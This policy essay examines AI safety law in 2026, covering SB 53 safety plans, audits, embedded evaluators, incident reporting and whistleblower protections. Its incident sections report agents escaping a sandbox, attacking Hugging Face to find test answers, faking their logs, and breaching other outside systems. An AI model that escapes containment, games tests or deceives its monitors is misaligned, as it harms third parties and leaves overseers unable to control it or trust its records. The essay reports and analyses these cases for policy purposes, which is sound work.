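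SB 53 has a defence for statements that a company makes in good faith, but the defence doesn't cover breaking the framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not be a defence. It is also unclear when a clarification counts as a change. A company has to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but SB 53 has no such rule for a sentence in a system card that is presented as a clarification of the existing text.

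I think this was a partial success for disclosure, since the Midas Project could compare the plan with the release only because OpenAI had published both.

The dispute was possible only because the plan was public. But no regulator has publicly said who was right, so other companies still don't know how strictly they must follow the wording of their own plans. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it, and be honest about it.

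California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Attorneys general from several states had also cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

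Attorney General Rob Bonta's use of general laws makes sense because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court order matters more than the fine because he is seeking only $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also says the true extent of the problem is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says its response has been extensive and transparent, and it has published a technical report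 and a separate independent one. No court has ruled on any of this. Ten months after SB 53 took effect, Bonta was using subpoenas to find out what OpenAI's unreleased models had done, and he said he hadn't got an answer.

### Why published plans can fail

A safety plan can be too vague to violate. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky conceded that company commitments were often vague and poorly justified, but he defended them as first drafts. Careful research on AI risk could take decades, so he preferred companies to try something, notice the problems and revise it. He suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its plan and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Critics can do this using the annual reviews and published justifications that SB 53 requires, though a company can still weaken its plan if it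 explains why.

Companies can also write safety plans to satisfy the law rather than to improve safety. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He thinks this shows that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. There may be an innocent explanation, since fines for breaking legal promises encourage companies to promise less than they aim to do. Zvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he has the same doubt about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

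SB 53 lets a company redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of this is sensible, since an exact description of a model's safeguards would help people defeat them. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to read the full text. The EU's Code handles this better by giving the AI Office the unredacted document.

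Even an honest, detailed report is the company's account of its own work. Ball, who had proposed a disclosure law in 2025, later raised this objection in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He asks readers to imagine that Walmart had to publish its accounts but nobody audited them. Walmart could satisfy the law by reporting an income figure that investors had no way to check. He argues that people trust company accounts mainly because auditors check them, and that no similar mechanism checks whether AI laboratories comply with their safety plans.

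The largest gap in public disclosure is the period before release. A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue might start training a model in January, use it for its own research from April and sell access from September. Its general safety framework would already be online. The Office of Emergency Services might receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use by July, but the public would get its first document about this particular model in September, after five months of internal use.

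People who fear that AI systems will speed up AI research see those five months as the dangerous ones. The safeguards may also be different then. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI puts protections in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. If that is true, readers of a report on the released model learn little about the version that OpenAI's staff were testing.

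### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to directly address self-grading by AI developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish afterwards. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

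If an audit checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan could pass. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal on an online forum, would have the government define a safety standard first. An independent body would then check each model against that standard before release, and a regulator could block any model that failed. This is much closer to licensing than anything in the state laws. Writing the standard would be the hard part, because there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough.

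*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how thorough an audit was. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also says the system needs many more auditors, credible oversight of them and clear liability rules. These don't exist yet, and Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to prepare.

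The companies' own proposals have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for national regulation for specifying how it would override state laws in far more detail than how measurements would be made or who would do the assessments. OpenAI would benefit from the override early, while policymakers would still have to build most of what the regime needs to work.

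Two California bills from 2025 were meant to supply some of the missing institutions. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 would have let the state approve private expert bodies, which could then certify that a developer met suitable safety standards. An early version of SB 813 would also have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Neither bill became law that year.

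But the idea behind SB 813 has spread. Virginia ordered a formal study of it in April 2026, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a group that campaigns for the idea. Connecticut followed in May with a voluntary pilot in which the state sets the safety outcomes and independent experts check whether companies achieve them.

Legal protection for certified companies is disputed. Companies might not volunteer for audits without some reward, but this protection would leave victims with less recourse if the auditor made a mistake. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and Zvi agrees.

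### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit reviews past events, and a lot can happen at an AI company in a year. Leicht's *Send Them In* therefore proposes that a few people from an outside organisation work permanently inside each laboratory, reading its internal messages, inspecting its logs and questioning its executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. He also doubts that anyone can attribute these risks neatly to individual models, which is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating companies.

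Amodei now proposes to make this compulsory. In June 2026 he had already said that transparency was no longer enough, citing the effect of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, sets out five principles for legislation. Three of them are about finding out what companies are doing:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
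- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with access like that of an employee. They might come from the government or from licensed private bodies, much as supervisors sit inside large banks.

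The other two principles would limit how fast companies can use new models to build better ones, and would tie further progress to safety requirements.

The proposal to assess risks before training would close much of the gap in SB 53, and evaluators inside the company could check whether an assessment was honest. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators and begun working with them, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Zvi calls the commitment excellent but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily can't insist on seeing a document, which is a good argument for giving them a legal right of access. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for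 internal and external auditors, but AP notes that it is voluntary.

The strongest attack on these ideas concerns who the evaluators would be. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative website, argues that the people qualified to do the work belong to a small movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Amodei's plan would put his associates in charge of his competitors. The column claims much more than it proves, and treats almost the whole field as an arm of one company. But the pool of experts is small, and a competitor could reasonably object to an evaluator who had taken money from Anthropic. Licensing rules on conflicts of interest, or employing the evaluators directly in government, would address most of that objection.

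Hot Air also objects that a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which it says appears in Anthropic's sample legislation, would cover companies far behind the frontier. The framework Anthropic published in June uses the same number, but covers a developer only if it also earns over $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would cover few small companies. The column's other objection is that Chinese laboratories would ignore an American law. This is a stronger argument against the power to block a model than against disclosure, since publishing a report takes a company little time.

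Agreement on these measures starts to weaken over that power to block. Ball's 2025 proposal was acceptable to opponents of heavy regulation because it left development alone, and he could later ask for audits without changing that. A government that can stop a training run would be harder for them to accept. On the other side, Zvi supports Amodei's testing and audit principles but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough, and what would happen if it wasn't. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, responded to the essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

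## Reporting AI incidents to governments

Besides describing their intentions in a safety plan, companies can be required to notify an authority when an AI system causes a defined kind of harm or comes close to it. California has required such reports since January 2026, and several incidents tested the rule that summer. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

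### From the incident to the report

A reporting law has to specify what counts as an incident, what starts the reporting period, how long the company has to report, who receives the report and what the recipient does with it. The definition of an incident matters most, because a short deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the event.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

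1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which again means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

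Only the fourth kind of incident covers near misses. The others require actual harm, partly because of late amendments, according to a September 2025 bill analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also counts stolen weights if they lead to property damage.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the same terms for New York's RAISE Act, but legislators got her to accept 72 hours, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. They also changed the starting point to when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company has strong evidence of a qualifying incident on a Monday but doesn't confirm it for three weeks, New York's deadline is the Thursday of the first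 week. In California, the company could argue that it has 15 days from confirmation, or about five weeks in all.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include a death, serious harm to somebody's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The model's contribution can be indirect. Providers must report "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention.

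| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level of harm | One injury, or no injury for some kinds of deception | Closely follows California | Serious harm to one person, to property or to the environment, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
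| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
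| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Same | Also the cause, the company's response and follow-up reports |

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. The office must review reports from developers but can ignore those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives it no power to demand more documents or to order a developer to fix anything. Only large developers can be fined for failing to report, and the same fines apply to breaking a safety plan.

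California and New York can both let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if one is created. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York would still require copies of the federal reports at the same time. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so a federal system could leave the state's officials knowing less than they do now.

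### The aviation model and its limits

People who design incident reporting systems usually start from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and close calls. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator normally won't fine or suspend someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

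Removing names from incident reports works in aviation partly because there are so many pilots. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report would reveal its author even without a name on it. The 1974 case also had a simple remedy, since a clearer procedure protected everyone who flew that approach. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for a model that breaks rules to get a better test score, and the next model may fail differently.

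Aviation has confidential reporting, but airlines must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, and the board's investigators take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. AI has no such body, and the company that had the accident keeps the logs. SB 53 keeps reports confidential, as aviation does, but it doesn't provide for independent investigators or protect people who report their own mistakes from punishment.

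### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual filters switched off. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents found a way online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The research group METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

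Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own discovery to 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Hugging Face's security team therefore brought the attack to light, and no reporting law played a part. OpenAI says it also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

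At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The attack clearly didn't meet the threshold for the three categories that require actual harm, since nobody died or was injured and no one has put the damage near $1 billion.

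The fourth category is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reports that this exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The remaining question is whether they did so in a way that showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and an unsupervised cyberattack on an outside company is at least some evidence that they did.

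Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the logs. But there is no public record of the state revisiting the question or of a court ruling on it.

New York's law probably would not have helped even if it had been in force. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 23 July, but only if the attack met a definition much like California's. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of that state's bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack too.

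The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed the Code, which would have given it five days, until 25 July, to report the incident if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Even if OpenAI had broken the rules, the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August. A report to the AI Office would also have been confidential, so the public wouldn't have seen it.

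### Breaches that companies found late

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to announce them. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Hugging Face attack prompted a search of old records.

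SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report, since Anthropic described no injuries and the tests were aimed at hacking. The Code might have required one if the breaches were serious, but its five-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic realised its models were involved. At least three months passed between the first breach and the announcement. None of these laws limits how long a company can take to notice a breach.

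This gap also appears in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out. If the incident had met the American definitions, OpenAI would have missed New York's deadline whichever day in August it found out, and would have met California's only if it had found out on 26 August or later.

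But those definitions didn't cover the incident unless somebody was hurt or the agents had also deceived OpenAI, and the EU's rules aren't aimed at harm done in Australia. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to give notice of a breach. If the agents had exposed patients' records, that law might have applied to the people who run the portal, but they could only report a breach they knew about. The law put no matching duty on the company whose agents got in. American data-breach laws similarly require the hacked company to disclose the breach, KQED points out.

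In another case, Mission Local reports, Reuters connected OpenAI in September to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Hugging Face's engineers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reuters each revealed at least one of these incidents, and none came to light through a mandatory report.

### What each group wants from a report

Moderates mostly want reports so that companies and governments can learn what went wrong and fix it. The preamble to SB 53 argues for timely reports so that the state can "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" as dangerous capabilities appear. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, writes in AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that governments need someone to alert them. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline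 for AI incidents, and he sees in every incident a lesson about how to build AI more carefully.

Pessimists find the lessons from incident reports less useful, because if methods like today's can't produce a safe superintelligence, fixing one failure only lets a company continue until a worse one happens. They value the reports as warnings that might persuade a government to stop development while the worst that agents do is still stealing test answers.

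Moderates want incident reports so that problems can be repaired, while pessimists want them as warnings, and these purposes call for different designs. A confidential, very detailed report to a few engineers is best for repair. A warning has to reach voters and legislators, so it should be public and quick, even if some details turn out to be wrong. SB 53's confidential reports therefore suit moderates better. A pessimist would not be reassured if the reports stopped, because a more capable model might be better at hiding its misbehavior.

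The events of 2026 clearly moved people towards stronger rules and a slower pace, but not clearly towards a halt. Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They asked the companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They didn't ask for a halt, and Wiener has declined to call for one because anyone can already get powerful open models. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

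Amodei shifted to a similar position. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants to slow down at what he calls the "most treacherous" part of the journey. Others hardly changed their views. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

The attack's effect on public opinion is harder to measure. AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, but a single poll taken after the attack can't show how much the attack changed people's views. Pessimists can also fairly reply that these were small warnings, with no deaths. But that makes their plan look risky, since it would depend on an accident bad enough to change minds and still small enough to recover from.

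### Objections to incident reporting

After the summer, the most common complaint was that the definitions are too narrow. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal, which would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly, but the quoted passage doesn't mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds. Engadget calls the proposal a surprising reversal, while Diario TI sees a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor criticised a patchwork of state rules without naming SB 53.

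A wide definition also has drawbacks. If companies had to report every agent that tried something outside its instructions, a small office could receive thousands of reports and miss a serious one. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that how officials sort urgent reports from the rest is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. An amendment covering unauthorised access to any outside organisation's systems would be a sensible compromise. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the three breaches at Anthropic and the Medicare case, without requiring a report each time a model misbehaved harmlessly inside a test.

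Companies may also fail to report incidents that do qualify. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In July KQED counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having disclosed containment failures, and Meta has since disclosed one. Other developers may have had none, or they may not have looked, since a deadline that starts at discovery gives them little reason to. OpenAI's proposal is therefore better than it first appears, because a company that must monitor its models can't avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

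Fines can discourage companies from failing to report incidents, but SB 53's are small for companies of this size. Victims can also report incidents, and Hugging Face could have done so through California's portal, though the office would not have had to read the report. Victims often can't tell that an AI system was responsible, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were involved until OpenAI disclosed it publicly. The AI company's employees are more likely to know.

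Even when California's office receives a report, it can't investigate the incident. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, depended on OpenAI's permission. They could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but said it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

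Supporters can reply that an agency doesn't need to do everything because the Attorney General can issue subpoenas, although Bonta's dispute with OpenAI shows that they may produce little. Few people can do this work, but the state has begun to hire some, including one of the *Trust but Verify* writers, who now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Creating an equivalent of aviation's accident investigators, with a legal right to the logs, would help much more than shortening the deadline.

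The companies' best argument for secrecy is that a report may include exactly how an agent escaped, and someone else could use the same route. SB 53 therefore exempts these reports from California's public records law. Secrecy is reasonable until the flaw is fixed, and a collection of such reports would attract hackers, but the argument is much weaker after the fix. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an incident law could do the same.

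The public can't yet see how many reports California has received, if any. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's first summary is due a year later. California's summaries will combine anonymized reports and leave out anything that might compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to remove almost everything useful to keep companies anonymous. Even a complete count could mislead, since an attack by 700 agents would probably appear as one incident.

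## Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees may know that their company has skipped a safety test or lost control of an AI agent long before any regulator does. But they can lose their jobs and much of their wealth for reporting it, and ordinary whistleblower law may not protect them.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law misses AI risk

Whistleblower law often protects only people who report illegal acts. California's general whistleblower statute prohibits retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But a company can train a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous without breaking any law. Before 2026, an employee who reported this to the state had no protection under the statute. The statute also leaves out contractors, who often test AI models for weaknesses, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

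New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. The state's RAISE Act relies on that law to protect AI employees.

Confidentiality agreements can keep employees quiet even when the law is on their side, because few want to find out in court whether an agreement is enforceable. Non-disparagement agreements go further and prohibit criticism of the company, even when it reveals no secrets.

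William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in February 2024, later told a Senate hearing that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also prohibited them from telling anyone they had signed it. Kokotajlo, who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, refused to sign. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former staff from their promises.

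In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who share confidential information about risks with the public after other channels have failed.

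### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 extended California's whistleblower protections to employees who report some dangerous but legal conduct. Whether the law protects a particular employee depends on their job, what they report, whom they tell and how good their grounds are.

The new protection applies only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Early drafts covered every employee, contractor and board member. Legislators narrowed the definition in the first week of September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and Wiener later said he couldn't recall the details. LawAI thinks a court could read the final definition broadly enough to include information-security staff, or narrowly enough to include only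 part of the safety team.

Employees who aren't covered can still use the general statute to report a violation of SB 53. Any employee can therefore safely report that a company has broken its own safety plan, but only a covered employee can safely report that the plan isn't working even though the company is following it.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which must meet the usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. LawAI points out that someone who expects 49 deaths, or hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, would not qualify. A cyberattack directed by a human is also excluded, regardless of its size.

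Under SB 53, the danger an employee reports only has to be foreseeable. The law mentions death and injury in its definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines whose job is covered. San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it claims that protection mostly begins only after somebody has been hurt.

The employee can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and the Office of Emergency Services are not on the list for dangers that break no law, even though companies send incident reports to that office. The Attorney General may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but the public can't get it through a records request.

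SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, where employees need only good faith to make a report. Developers must update the employee every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any executive the report accuses. An employee who uses the channel in good faith but without reasonable cause may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would use the good-faith standard throughout, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

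SB 53's rules for lawsuits favour the employee. The employee must show that reporting probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Frontier developers also can't make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Nothing in the law explicitly covers threats to equity, which started the OpenAI dispute.

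Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI had wanted to tell the Attorney General about the Hugging Face attack before the company announced it. Under SB 53, an unsupervised AI cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the engineer would also have needed reasonable grounds to fear harm above the law's threshold. Reporting that the attack had broken hacking laws, or that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework, would probably have been safer. The engineer would have needed a lawyer to choose between these routes when speed mattered.

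### The federal bill and the European channel

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, in any role at any company, who report violations of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, which should appeal to people who worry more about China than about extinction.

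Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force the employee into private arbitration first.

The bill was still in the Senate's health, education and labour committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chair to back the bill.

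Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the Act, say in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that its phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would make a whistleblower prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company could then cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and add fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation.

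The bill also leaves gaps in protection for people who are well placed to notice problems. It might not protect evaluators at outside testing organisations, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the AI company. This gap will matter more if companies admit embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes. Many AI researchers are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, and the bill doesn't prohibit a company from retaliating by withdrawing sponsorship. It also doesn't specify whether back pay includes unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures suggesting that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

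The EU's AI Office already runs a channel where people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first reporting channel to specialise in AI. The EU's general whistleblower directive also protects some people who go public after official channels fail, and it covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

| | California SB 53 | Federal bill | EU channel and whistleblower directive |
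|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In committee in July 2026 | Operating |
| Who is protected | Covered employees for dangers, all employees for violations | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Workers, contractors and some of their relatives |
| What they can report | Violations of law and catastrophic risks | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, badly handled dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
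| Who receives reports | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | AI Office |
| Protection for going public | No | No | In limited circumstances |
| Main remedies | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Depend on national law |

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has the expertise to handle them. That could get a report to someone who understands it, but it would do little to protect an employee in San Francisco whose company fired them.

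### Paying for tips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report violations of export controls, the rules that limit foreign sales of advanced AI chips. A person whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. FDD Action (2026) says awards under the House version would apply only to enforcement actions above $1 million. Foreign citizens could also claim a reward, according to Rep. Kean's office. This would help when the evidence is abroad.

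The Senate's version would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, 120 days to open a secure website for reports and 60 days to start investigating a credible one. The bureau would then update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A dedicated fund, financed by fines, would pay whistleblower awards, and employers couldn't retaliate against staff who lawfully report a violation.

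The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, meaning no senator objected. A month earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to WTF Vote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The full House had not voted on either version by June and does not appear to have done so since. Such wide support suggests that the delay is due to limited time on the House calendar rather than opposition.

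Rewards would be harder to use for AI safety. They depend on fines, and a company pays no fine for a danger that breaks no law. Even if California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum fine, a whistleblower would get $300,000 for a single violation, or about half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Smuggling is also easier to prove than a risk that a model will escape its developer's control.

### What employees have done so far

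Nobody outside the government yet knows how many employees have used SB 53's protections. The Attorney General must publish anonymized yearly totals starting in January 2027. None of the incidents in the summer of 2026 is known to have been revealed by an employee's report to the state, though such a report would be confidential.

Company policies vary, and staff don't always know what is in them. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and in its 2024 safety policy Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, campaigns for more companies to publish their policies, which would let job applicants compare them. However, a company can change its policy, and a policy gives employees little protection from the company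 that wrote it.

People who left AI companies over safety have mostly spoken in public rather than to regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development frightened him. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril. Neither revealed a specific hidden danger, so a whistleblower statute would have done little to protect them, and they mainly needed freedom from non-disparagement clauses.

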